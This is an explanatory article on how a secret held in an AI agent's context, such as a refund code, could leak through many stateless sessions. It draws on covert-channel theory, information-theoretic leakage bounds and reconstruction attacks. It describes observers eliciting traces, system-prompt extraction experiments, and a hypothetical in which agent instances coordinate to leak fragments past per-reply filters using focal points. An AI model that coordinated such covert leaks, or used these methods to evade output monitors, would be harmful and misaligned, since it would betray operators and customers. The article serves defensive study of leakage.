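# Can a secret leak piece by piece through many separate AI agent sessions?

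## What is a stateless agent session, and what counts as a leak?

An AI agent is a language model that can look things up, run programs and send messages on someone's behalf. It often has to hold information that outsiders should not learn, such as passwords, customer records or a company's internal rules. An operator may run the same agent thousands of times a day, each time from a clean start, and each run leaves something in public view, such as a reply, a file or a request to a website. A secret can escape all at once, when an agent writes it out, or gradually, when many outputs each reveal too little of it to matter on their own and somebody collects enough of them. Research on gradual leaks draws on information theory, which dates from the 1940s and supplies the units of measurement, and on a much newer literature about the privacy of language-model agents.

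A support agent at an online shop might have instructions that contain a four-digit code staff use to approve refunds, along with an order never to reveal it. The agent answers thousands of customers, each in a separate session, and never writes the code in a reply. An observer who sees only what any customer sees collects the replies, perhaps by posing as a series of customers, and tries to work out the code from them. The adversary in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) is in the same position. It reads the text the model produces but has no access to the probabilities or internal states behind it.

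### Agents, instances, sessions and contexts

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agent privacy, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. On each pass, the model decides what to do next, does it and looks at the result. It repeats this until the task is finished. At the shop, the agent might search for a missing parcel on one pass, and on the last it replies to the customer.

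Companies that sell agents use the word "agent" a little differently. Anthropic's guide *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines an agent as a configuration of a model, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and a set of tools. The operator creates it once and refers to it in every session. An agent session is then one run of that configuration, from its first instruction to its last output, so the shop has one agent and thousands of sessions.

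An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) instead defines an instance by a user and a history of interaction. For the shop, both definitions identify the same instances, since each customer gets a separate session and each session has its own running copy.

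Outside systems often cannot tell these copies apart. A draft standard submitted to the IETF (2026), which sets technical standards for the internet, describes platforms that register a single identity and run many agent instances under it at once. The servers those instances contact can identify the platform but not the individual instance.

The context is the text a model works from during a session: the operator's instructions, the customer's messages, any files it opens and whatever its tools return. The refund code is in the context because the operator supplies it again in each session. Much earlier privacy research dealt with a separate problem, secrets that a model had memorised from its training data. The rest of the context changes between sessions, as one customer asks about a parcel and another about a broken kettle, but the line containing the code is the same in all of them.

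### What statelessness removes, and what it leaves in place

A stateless agent carries nothing over from earlier sessions except what the operator supplies again or leaves in a shared place. The simplest case is a single request to a model. Anthropic's basic API is stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation has to resend all of it with every request.

Sessions with tools work one level up from this. Anthropic calls its managed agents "stateful" because a session keeps its conversation and files while it runs and can resume after a pause. The term can mislead, because each new session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever state the agent built up is gone when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that what a model works out during a run exists as temporary values inside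 the computation, which typically disappear when the run finishes, while the weights remain.

So when the support agent serves its four-thousandth customer, it has no record of the previous 3,999. It cannot use memory of an earlier session to continue a disclosure that session began. It also cannot tell that earlier sessions have already revealed something, or keep a tally and become more careful.

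Several things do stay the same from session to session. The model's weights don't change, so if the presence of the code affects how the model phrases its replies, that effect recurs. Each session starts with the same instructions, word for word. The code also continues to approve refunds until somebody changes it, so a trace from a reply in March still helps the observer in June.

Some deployments add a shared store, which is a cache, file area or memory service that more than one session can read and write. Anthropic's version is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder, and changes sync across the sessions that share it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that several agents can work in the same store at once, with different access rights. Once sessions can write to such a store, they are no longer strictly stateless. Lahjouji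 and Colaco warn that information written to memory in one session can appear in another session with a different user. A read-only store is less of a concern here because no session can leave anything in it for the next.

Statelessness limits only the agent, so an observer can still save its replies. The operator can save them too. Anthropic, for example, keeps session transcripts until its customer deletes them. The record needed to spot a gradual leak may therefore exist, though the agent cannot consult it.

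### Measuring a leak in bits

To ask whether a reply gave something away, one needs a measure of how much there was to give. That measure is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced for the study of telegraphs and telephones. NIST's *Entropy*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts it in terms of security: the amount of uncertainty an attacker faces in determining a secret. For a secret X, the formula is

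H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the secret has the value x, given what the observer already knows, and the sum runs over all possible values. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin will land heads.

When all N possible values are equally likely, the formula simplifies to log₂ N. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so it holds log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, which is about 3.3 bits per digit. A random 128-bit key, the kind software uses to encrypt data, holds 128 bits, about as much as a random 39-digit number.

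The word "random" matters in both cases. If the shop's manager chose 1234 half the time and otherwise picked at random from the remaining codes, the entropy would drop to about 7.6 bits, but an observer who knew the manager's habits would have a 50% chance of guessing the code on the first try. Entropy is an average over all the possible values, so it can make a badly chosen secret look safer than it is.

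Leakage is the fall in this uncertainty. If Y stands for what the observer sees, the leakage is the mutual information between the secret and the output:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the secret that remains, on average, after the observer has seen the output:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

The outer sum runs over the possible outputs and the inner sum over the possible secrets. Lecture slides from Boston University define leakage this way, as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), a thesis on how systems disclose what they should conceal, notes that other measures of uncertainty could be used for both terms. With Shannon's entropy, the difference equals mutual information.

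Suppose a reply reveals whether the refund code begins with a 7. If the code does begin with a 7, which happens one time in ten, 1,000 codes remain and the observer has gained 3.3 bits. If it doesn't, 9,000 codes remain and the gain is only 0.15 bits. The mutual information is the average of these two gains, weighted by their probabilities, which is about 0.47 bits. Such a reply is a fragment because it narrows the secret down without revealing it.

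Real traces may be far fainter. Suppose a phrase appears in 51 per cent of replies when the code is even and in 49 per cent when it is odd. A single reply then leaks about 0.0003 bits. No reader would notice the leak, because the phrase is innocent and appears almost as often either way. The leakage would be exactly zero only if the replies did not depend on the code at all.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on the secret. If an observer learned ten of the refund code's 13.3 bits, about ten candidates would remain, few enough to try by hand. Learning ten bits of a random 128-bit key would still leave 118 bits of uncertainty, which is too many possibilities to search.

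### Why every reply can pass the check

The shop might put a filter between the agent and its customers. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that when a language model only answered questions, an operator could enforce privacy at one place, the final answer. They argue that agents have removed this single point of control, partly because an agent spreads its work over many steps, tools and data stores. The support agent has a narrower problem, which remains even if it releases information only through its replies.

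Part of the difficulty is what filters look for. Fairoze and colleagues describe the usual filter as a linguistic judge that searches the text for the secret itself, a paraphrase of it, or a direct implication. Such a judge does not examine response length, formatting or small shifts of style, which can also vary with what is in the context.

A better detector would not be enough, because the filter examines one reply at a time while an observer can combine many. In the earlier example, a phrase appears in 51 per cent of replies if the code is even and 49 per cent if it is odd. Even an ideal filter that blocks any reply leaking more than a hundredth of a bit would let every reply through, because each leaks far less than that. After 10,000 replies, the observer expects to have seen the phrase about 5,100 times if the code is even and about 4,900 times if it is odd. If the replies vary independently,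 chance will usually shift the count by only 50 or so. The observer can therefore tell even from odd with nearly 98 per cent accuracy, which halves the number of possible codes.

The filter limits I(X;Yᵢ), the leakage from each reply Yᵢ, but the shop needs a limit on I(X;Y₁,…,Yₙ), the leakage from all n replies together. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) makes the same distinction for a pipeline in which each agent holds private information and passes its output to the next. It concludes that limits on individual agents do not by themselves guarantee the privacy of the whole system. The total leakage can never exceed the entropy of the secret, and how fast it grows depends on how much the outputs repeat one another.

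Lahjouji and Colaco call this kind of disclosure compositional leakage. They define it as responses that are "each within policy" combining to disclose something that none of them discloses alone, whether across the steps of one agent or the messages of several. They call it inference if an observer can deduce a hidden fact from one response, and composition if the deduction needs two or more. Strictly, each of the shop's replies discloses a little, so the definition depends on a policy that treats amounts below some level as no disclosure.

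The survey's main example comes from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025). One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can infer that a named man is monitoring himself for heart trouble, a fact that appears in none of their records. No agent in that example has the whole secret, whereas every session at the shop holds the complete refund code, and exposure to it accumulates across sessions. A rule that keeps sensitive records apart could therefore help protect the man's privacy, but it would not protect the refund code.

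### Accident, elicitation and coordination

A secret can build up across sessions in three quite different ways, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The traces may be accidental. Customers ask ordinary questions and the agent answers them properly, but the code's presence in the context slightly changes the wording. Only the observer who reads the answers is trying to learn the code. Fairoze and colleagues call this kind of adversary passive because it relies on statistical patterns already present in harmless outputs.

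An outsider may instead elicit the fragments. Patil and colleagues have their adversary question one agent after another and add each answer to what it already knows. Fairoze and colleagues go further with an "active adversary", which words its requests to make the secret affect the reply more strongly. Their passive adversary may also choose which ordinary request to send next, which somewhat blurs the border with accidental leakage, but a leak is elicited only if the request creates the trace rather than finding one already there.

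The remaining possibility is coordination, in which several instances, each in its own session, deliberately reveal different parts of the code so that someone can collect them and assemble the whole. Their ordinary replies would then serve as a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. Coordination requires far more of the agent than the other two possibilities. Each instance would have to pursue the same aim and choose a part that fits with the others' choices without seeing their replies, unless a shared store let the sessions leave each other notes.

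## What does the theory of covert channels say can be prevented?

Computer scientists faced a version of the shop's problem in the early 1970s, when many people's programs ran on one shared machine and somebody might give private data to a program that a stranger had written. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop such a program from passing the data on. In his example, a customer uses a service program to work on data that the service's owner should not see. The customer can complain if the service gives wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

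The service's owner has to receive a bill to get paid, and the service can make the amount depend on the customer's data. A customer who expects to pay around forty dollars cannot tell whether the cents encode some of that data. The cents alone have 100 possible values, enough for up to 6.6 bits per bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more.

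### Lampson's rules, and the paths they leave open

Lampson began by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, because a program with memory could collect data and return it the next time its owner called the program. A stateless agent with no shared store meets this requirement. But he treated this requirement as the easy part, and most of his note is about leaks that need no memory.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to stop these leaks. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs that were either confined too or trusted by the customer. The operating system has to be trusted, and a confined program can signal through it in a surprising number of ways.

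Some leaks run through storage, such as a file that the service writes and its owner reads later. Others run through intended outputs, such as the bill, and Lampson called these "legitimate" channels. He reserved "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for information at all, such as a program's load on the machine, which another program can detect as a slowdown.

By that definition, the support agent's replies are a legitimate channel, even when they carry traces of the refund code. Later usage is broader. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985), applies "covert channel" to any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy, which would include the replies. It distinguishes storage channels, in which one process writes something that another can read, directly or indirectly,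 from timing channels, in which one process alters the response times that another observes. The wording of the support agent's reply would be a storage channel, and the delay before it would be a timing channel.

Lampson's remedy for leaks through both the bill and the system load was "masking", in which the customer determines everything the service puts into the channel. The customer can work out the bill from a published price list, and the service can then accept or refuse the job, much as companies already did with purchase orders. Masking a support agent would leave it little to do, because somebody else would decide every word of its replies.

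### Noninterference, the ideal of zero leakage

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise meaning to the idea that nothing gets through. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any sequence w of commands that users might give the system, delete every command from the first group G, and compare what a user u in the second group sees in the two cases:

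output to u after w = output to u after w with G's commands deleted

G does not interfere if the two outputs match for every possible sequence and every such user. SRI, the research institute where the two worked, credits the theory with giving military security policies a formal basis.

Their model has no randomness, whereas a language model may word the same answer differently each time. The natural equivalent for the shop is that each possible reply must have the same probability whatever the refund code is. An observer could then collect any number of replies without learning anything about the code. Keeping the code out of the agent's context would achieve this, provided nothing else the agent reads depends on the code.

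Many systems cannot meet this standard because their job is to reveal something about the secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of an election, which has to publish a total that depends on the secret votes. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules one out. If the support agent checked refund codes that staff typed in, a single random try would leak about 0.0015 bits on average, and the shop could not prevent that without removing the check.

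Once a policy permits some outputs that depend on the secret, noninterference does not determine what an observer can infer by combining them. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly say that their approach does not address this "aggregation problem", in which somebody uses logic or statistics to infer unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have.

### From removing channels to limiting their capacity

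Even where zero leakage was possible in principle, designers had trouble achieving it. Lampson proposed listing every channel and blocking each one, but he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

The need for reliable communication also makes covert channels hard to remove. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a payroll database in which a less secret part of the system sends work to a more secret part, which returns an acknowledgement. The more secret part can leak information by varying when it sends the acknowledgement, which creates a timing channel. Removing acknowledgements would close this channel, but the sender then couldn't confirm that its message had arrived and might erase records of hours that nobody has paid for. The paper concludes that designers could never completely eliminate covert channels from many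 practical high-security systems.

If some channels had to stay, designers needed to know how bad each one was. Millen (1987) pointed out that the existing models could show only whether information flowed, however small the amount, and not how fast. He turned to Shannon's theory of communication, in which the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry:

C = max I(X;Y)

Here X is the sender's input, Y is what the receiver gets, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of the input. The result is in bits per use. To get a rate in bits per second, one divides the mutual information by the average time per use and then maximizes the ratio.

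By the formula, adding noise to a channel or slowing it down should weaken it, but both tend to hurt honest users. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which an update succeeds only if everyone with a copy votes for it, so one user's votes can signal to another. The system can add noise by making votes fail at random. With 15 users and no random failures, the channel carries one bit per attempt. If each vote fails 20 per cent of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.03 bits per attempt, but an honest update then takes about 28 attempts on average. They had also designed a buffer, the "pump", that adds random delays to acknowledgements based on recent response times, and they reported that it lowered capacity without this loss of performance.

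Lampson had already mentioned limiting capacity as the cheaper alternative for a customer willing to accept some leakage. Metere (2026) takes much the same position on agents in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, a paper from a company that sells such protection. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or withholding a message, and therefore aims to make every channel too slow to carry a key or a customer record at a useful rate, and to measure the leakage that remains.

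### The 1985 figures

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria defined "too slow" numerically. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. They applied to computers that held information at several levels of secrecy.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels with a maximum below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because reducing them further could have a large cost. Wherever possible, the system should also be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect and deal with a significant leak.

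These rates look less comfortable next to a short secret. The times below assume that the channel runs at full speed without errors.

| Rate | Treatment in the 1985 criteria | Time for a 128-bit key | Time for the refund code (13.3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 1.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 13 seconds |
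| 1 bit per 10 seconds | Auditing wanted above this rate | 21 minutes 20 seconds | 2 minutes 13 seconds |

The figures make more sense for long documents than for short secrets. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte file would take about three months to leak, and somebody might well notice in that time. A 128-bit key would leak in about two minutes, and whoever has it may be able to read every file it protects.

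A rate per second is also a poor measure for agent sessions, because the observer can wait. In the earlier example, a phrase hints at whether the refund code is odd or even. If the shop sends a reply every 20 seconds, that channel runs nearly 7,000 times slower than the rate at which the criteria call for auditing. Yet the observer would need only a little over two days to collect the 10,000 replies that gave a reliable answer.

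### Why capacity misleads for short secrets

Moskowitz and Kang had a more basic objection, which is that capacity describes what happens in the long run. They imagined a channel without noise that sends one bit per use but gets slower each time. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, doubling every time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity in bits per tick is

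C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows without limit

This channel delivers a four-bit message in 15 ticks without error, even though its capacity is zero, which makes it perfectly safe by the usual measure. With a tick of one millisecond, the 14 bits needed to write any four-digit refund code would arrive in about 16 seconds, while a 128-bit key would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Zero capacity therefore protects the key but not the code. A channel that transmits 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterward also has zero capacity.

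They proposed adding a "small message criterion", under which a designer states how long a message must be, and how accurately and quickly it must arrive, for the leak to matter. They didn't suggest thresholds, because those depend on the secret. For the refund code, the length is about 13 bits, and the time allowed is however long the shop keeps the same code. The message doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because an observer who gets one digit wrong has only a few dozen codes left to try.

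### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Shannon's measure has another problem, which affects secrets of any length. Mutual information, like entropy, is an average, so it can be low even when there is a small chance that the whole secret leaks. Smith's paper is about quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much a program reveals about its secret inputs. By 2009 the field was settling on mutual information as its standard, and Smith argued that it does little to measure the obvious risk that an attacker guesses the secret correctly on the first try.

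Smith's alternative starts from that danger. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, and its min-entropy is the same quantity in bits:

V(X) = max p(x)

H∞(X) = −log₂ V(X)

When all values are equally likely, min-entropy and Shannon entropy agree. When they are not, the gap can be large. The manager who chose 1234 half the time had a code with 7.6 bits of Shannon entropy, but its min-entropy is just one bit. After the observer sees an output Y, the vulnerability becomes the average chance of a correct guess:

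V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)), where V(X) is the chance of guessing the secret X in one try and V(X|Y) is the average chance after observing Y. A leak of one bit doubles the chance of guessing right, and a leak of ten bits multiplies it by about a thousand.

The two measures disagree in a version of Smith's main example scaled down to the refund code. Suppose the shop can choose between two faulty agents, and all 10,000 codes are equally likely. Agent A writes out the whole code if it ends in 0, and otherwise reveals only that it doesn't end in 0. Agent B always reveals the last digit. A is safer by Shannon leakage, at about 1.5 bits against 3.3 for B. However, an observer can guess the code on the first try about 10 per cent of the time with A, against 0.1 per cent with B. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, at about 10 bits for A and 3.3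 for B.

The mismatch grows with the size of the secret. In Smith's example, applied to a 128-bit key, one program leaks 16.2 bits by Shannon's measure and lets an attacker guess the key one time in eight. Another leaks more, 17 bits, but gives the attacker only a one in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing it.

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains the difference by how often the channel runs. Mutual information suits many uses of a channel, while an attacker may receive only one output or a few. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) adds that Shannon capacity concerns messages a receiver can reconstruct reliably, whereas a leak may help a guesser who is still often wrong. It uses a stricter measure called maximal leakage, which is never smaller than the Shannon capacity when every value of the secret is possible:

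L = log₂ Σ max p(y|x)

The sum runs over the outputs y, and the maximum over the secrets x. For one reply containing or lacking the shop's telltale phrase, the Shannon leakage was about 0.0003 bits. The maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, a hundred times more, but it only raises the chance of correctly guessing odd or even from 50 to 51 per cent.

### Strategic confinement, when one fact does most of the harm

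An attacker may not want the whole secret. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to Lampson's customer, service and owner, and supposes that the service and the owner are learned agents that can reason about what to say and how the other will read it. The customer can check only that the bill is roughly plausible. Under classical theory, the leak still cannot exceed the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts that limit but denies that it also limits the harm.

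Suppose the customer's data is a person's financial record, thousands of bits long. An ordinary program that leaks one bit of it leaks an arbitrary one, and most of the bits are worthless by themselves. A strategic service could instead leak the answer to a single question, such as whether the person is likely to default on a loan. The owner has to know which question the bit answers, which would normally require the service and the owner to communicate. Schroeder de Witt argues that they may not need to if the question is a focal point, a choice that stands out so clearly to both that they settle on it separately. The channel then has to carry only the answer, so in the extreme case a single leaked bit causes nearly all the harm.

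This could be seen as just compression, since shared knowledge serves as a codebook that both sides already have, and information theory has always allowed for clever codes. Schroeder de Witt largely agrees about the codebook, but his concern is that a limit stated in bits doesn't restrict which information the sender keeps.

He allows that a limit on capacity still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

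- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little to make the same harmful fact stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition distinguishes a random key or refund code from a medical diagnosis. No single bit of a key or code causes most of the harm, because an attacker needs nearly all of the bits, so limiting the total number leaked works much as the classical theory expects. But if one person in a hundred has a disease, the answer to whether a given person has it holds only about 0.08 bits of entropy, and the capacity would have to be even lower than that to protect it.

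Keeping the channel's capacity below the fact's entropy prevents the channel from conveying the fact with certainty, but this may not be enough, because a good guess can also do harm. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, a noisy channel with a capacity of half a bit can still let the receiver answer correctly 89 per cent of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt requires that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. This stricter condition seems safer.

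Quantitative information flow offers a partial answer. Researchers in that field describe what an attacker wants with a gain function, which scores each possible guess against the actual secret. One gain function might reward only the full key, and another only the diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt objects that in these models the analyst fixes the gain function in advance, while strategic agents choose the most damaging fact for themselves. But *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites the "miracle" theorem, under which no gain function can produce more leakage than the channel's min-entropy capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage possible for any distribution of the secret.

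If the total min-entropy capacity is a tenth of a bit, the attacker's expected score can rise by at most 7 per cent, whichever fact the agents settle on. An even chance of knowing the diagnosis would become at most 54 per cent. A limit of one full bit gives no protection for a yes-or-no fact, because doubling an even chance gives certainty. The strategic argument is therefore strongest against limits of a bit or more, and against limits stated only as Shannon averages. A very small limit on min-entropy capacity restrains harm in this sense, but an operator would have to apply it to the combined total of every session the observer can see.

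Schroeder de Witt's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. No measurement is needed to show that one bit can carry a damaging yes-or-no answer, but it is doubtful whether real agents would meet the paper's assumptions. For focal points, he relies on studies in which language models converged on the same choices in coordination games, and he describes some of this work as preliminary. Agreeing on an obvious answer in a game is quite different from separately picking out the same damaging fact in a confidential record, which the paper does not measure. His claim that growing ability will help agents conceal signals more than it helps overseers find them also rests on reasoning about likely trends.

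How much the argument matters for the support agent depends on how the leak happens. No one plans accidental traces, so the first condition holds and a limit in bits keeps its ordinary meaning. An outsider who elicits the leak can pick the fact in advance and ask about it, so the outsider and the agent don't need a focal point. Instances that coordinate the leak among themselves need one, and for a secret as long as a key, the focal point would also have to determine which part each instance reveals.

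## When do harmless fragments add up to a secret?

To limit the total leakage about a secret, an operator has to know how leakages from separate sessions combine, which depends on what connects the sessions' outputs. If the secret is the only connection, the total leakage is at most the sum of the separate leakages. If the outputs also share a hidden random value, each can reveal nothing on its own, yet together they can disclose the whole secret.

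### The sum bound

Let X be the secret and Y₁,…,Yₙ the outputs of n sessions. Suppose the outputs are independent given the secret, which means that somebody who already knew the secret could not predict one output any better by reading the others. This is a reasonable starting point for stateless sessions, because no session sees what another has written. Then

I(X;Y₁,…,Yₙ) ≤ I(X;Y₁) + … + I(X;Yₙ)

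The proof relies on the symmetry of mutual information: the outputs reveal as much about the secret as the secret reveals about the outputs. The total leakage is therefore

I(X;Y₁,…,Yₙ) = H(Y₁,…,Yₙ) − H(Y₁,…,Yₙ|X)

The uncertainty about all the outputs together, H(Y₁,…,Yₙ), is at most H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ), because any resemblance between outputs can only make them easier to predict. Given the secret X, the outputs are independent, so H(Y₁,…,Yₙ|X) is exactly H(Y₁|X) + … + H(Yₙ|X). Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves H(Yᵢ) − H(Yᵢ|X) for each session, which is that session's own leakage, I(X;Yᵢ).

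The shop's four-digit refund code holds 13.3 bits. If each session leaks 0.1 bit, an observer needs at least 133 sessions to be certain of the code. If the shop cut the leakage to 0.01 bit per session, the minimum would rise to 1,329.

These figures are minimums, and the true number can be much larger. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum bound "weak" because the sum keeps growing with every output, while the total leakage never exceeds the entropy of the secret. In the earlier example, a telltale phrase is slightly more common in replies when the code is even. Over 10,000 replies, the separate leakages add up to about 2.9 bits, but the phrase depends only on whether the code is even, so it can reveal at most one bit.

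Wu and colleagues also worked out how fast the total approaches its ceiling when every output comes from the same process. The speed depends on the two values of the secret that are hardest to tell apart. If P and Q are the probabilities of each possible output y under those two values, the deciding quantity is their Chernoff information:

C = −min log₂ Σ P(y)^λ Q(y)^(1−λ)

The sum runs over the outputs, and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. After many outputs, the remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly as 2^(−nC). For the telltale phrase, C is about 0.0003, so the observer's remaining uncertainty about odd or even eventually halves with roughly every 3,500 further replies. The theorem describes the long run, and Wu and colleagues note that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of outputs. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows how the secret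 affects the probability of each output, which an observer of the support agent would first have to learn.

### What 133 sessions do not guarantee

An observer may get the code well before the 133rd session. Suppose the support agent has an independent 1 in 133 chance of writing out the whole code in each session, and otherwise writes nothing that depends on it. The average leakage is still 0.1 bit per session, but an observer has a 0.75 per cent chance of seeing the code in the first session and a better than even chance of seeing it within 92 sessions. The sum bound still holds because it applies to the average. After 133 sessions, there is only a 63 per cent chance that the observer has seen the code, and the average total leakage is about 8.4 bits.

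This agent looks much worse under maximal leakage, the stricter measure described in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. By that measure, each session leaks 6.3 bits, which corresponds to a 76-fold increase in the chance of guessing the code, from 0.01 to 0.76 per cent. A limit on maximal leakage also covers an adversary who chooses which fact about the secret to guess only after seeing the output.

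Wu and colleagues point out that maximal leakage obeys the same sum bound, but for this agent the bound soon becomes useless. After three sessions it reaches nearly 19 bits, more than the code contains, though the observer has only about a 2 per cent chance of having seen the code by then.

### From bits to numbers of questions

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn the sum bound into a minimum number of questions for an attacker who accepts some chance of error. If the secret has K equally likely values, each reply leaks I bits and the attacker tolerates an error probability of ε, the number of questions N must satisfy

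N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

This follows from the sum bound and Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty. If each session leaks 0.1 bit about the refund code, an observer needs at least 57 sessions to guess it correctly half the time and at least 110 to be right 90 per cent of the time. The minimum is inversely proportional to the leakage per session, so halving the leakage doubles the number of sessions needed.

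The paper's headline formula is shorter:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

The short formula is valid for secrets with many possible values, where it is a looser version of the other formula. Kaneko and Baldwin also apply it to yes-or-no facts, where it fails. If a reply states whether the refund code is even, it leaks one bit and the attacker needs only one question, but the short formula gives a minimum of seven for an error rate of 1 per cent.

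A similar difficulty arises when attackers choose each question after reading the earlier replies. For this case, Kaneko and Baldwin replace I with the leakage of the most revealing single question and conclude that N questions leak at most N times that much. But a question may reveal much more to someone who already knows part of the answer than to a newcomer.

Suppose an agent tells anyone the first digit of the code, but reveals the other three only to someone who states the first digit correctly. Two questions are then enough to learn all 13.3 bits. This exceeds the supposed limit of 6.6 bits, which is double the 3.3 bits that the more revealing question leaks to someone who knows nothing. The limit is valid if each question's leakage is measured by its capacity, the most it could leak given anything the attacker might already know. An operator who tests the agent with random, unrelated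 questions can therefore underestimate what a persistent questioner will learn.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the inverse relation on several attacks, including attempts to extract an operator's system prompt. They drew 1,000 test prompts at a time, repeated the test with five random seeds and allowed up to 2,000 questions per attack. An attack succeeded if the extracted text scored at least 0.80 against the real prompt on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap. Some attackers adapted their questions to the replies, while others used prepared rewordings regardless of the replies.

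For the adaptive attackers, the number of questions needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. None succeeded with fewer questions than the short formula's minimum. The non-adaptive attackers needed far more questions, and their results did not fit the inverse relation well. Attackers needed roughly a tenth as many questions when they could see the model's reasoning and word probabilities as well as its replies. These patterns held across all the kinds of attack in the study. The paper plots the results for system prompts alone but gives no separate numbers for them.

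The experiment supports the inverse relation, but it did not test whether an observer can assemble a secret from fragments. The researchers estimated how much each reply revealed about whether the attack would succeed, not how much information about the prompt it disclosed. An attack ended when the attacker obtained a close copy of the prompt, so the number of questions mostly reflects how long it took to find a request that worked.

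### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how an attacker can combine many partial answers from a statistical database, which answers questions about groups and is supposed to keep facts about individuals private. They showed that making each answer slightly wrong can fail to protect those facts.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database that holds one secret bit about each person, such as whether that person has a disease. The attacker knows everything else about the people in it and can ask how many people with some set of characteristics have a secret bit of 1, but cannot ask about anyone by name. Suppose the database covers 1,000 people and every answer may be wrong by up to 50. An attacker who can ask about every possible group can still recover the secret bits of at least 800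 people.

The attacker looks for any list of 1,000 bits that fits every answer to within 50. At least one exists, because the true list fits. If the attacker's list were wrong about more than 200 people, it would be wrong in the same direction about more than 100 of them, for example by giving 0 where the truth is 1. One of the questions covered exactly that group, and the attacker's list and the true list would give counts for it that differ by more than 100. But both counts are within 50 of the answer, so they can differ by at most 100. The attacker's list is therefore wrong about at most 200 people.

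This attack is impractical because 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups. But Dinur and Nissim found a much faster method that works when the answers are more accurate. The number of random questions it needs grows only in proportion to the number of people, provided the errors are well below the square root of that number. The square root is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million, or a tenth of a per cent. Larger errors defeat this method, but *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* warns that preventing reconstruction does not necessarily preserve privacy. For example, a database that answers from a random half of its records would stop an attacker from rebuilding the whole, but could still expose everybody in that half.

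Later research showed that the fast method still works if at least three-quarters of the answers are accurate enough. By 2020, some of the people who wrote *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* had attacked Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent reconstruction, and recovered data from it. The US Census Bureau carried out a much larger demonstration in 2018, which motivated it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a formal limit on what published results reveal about any one person.

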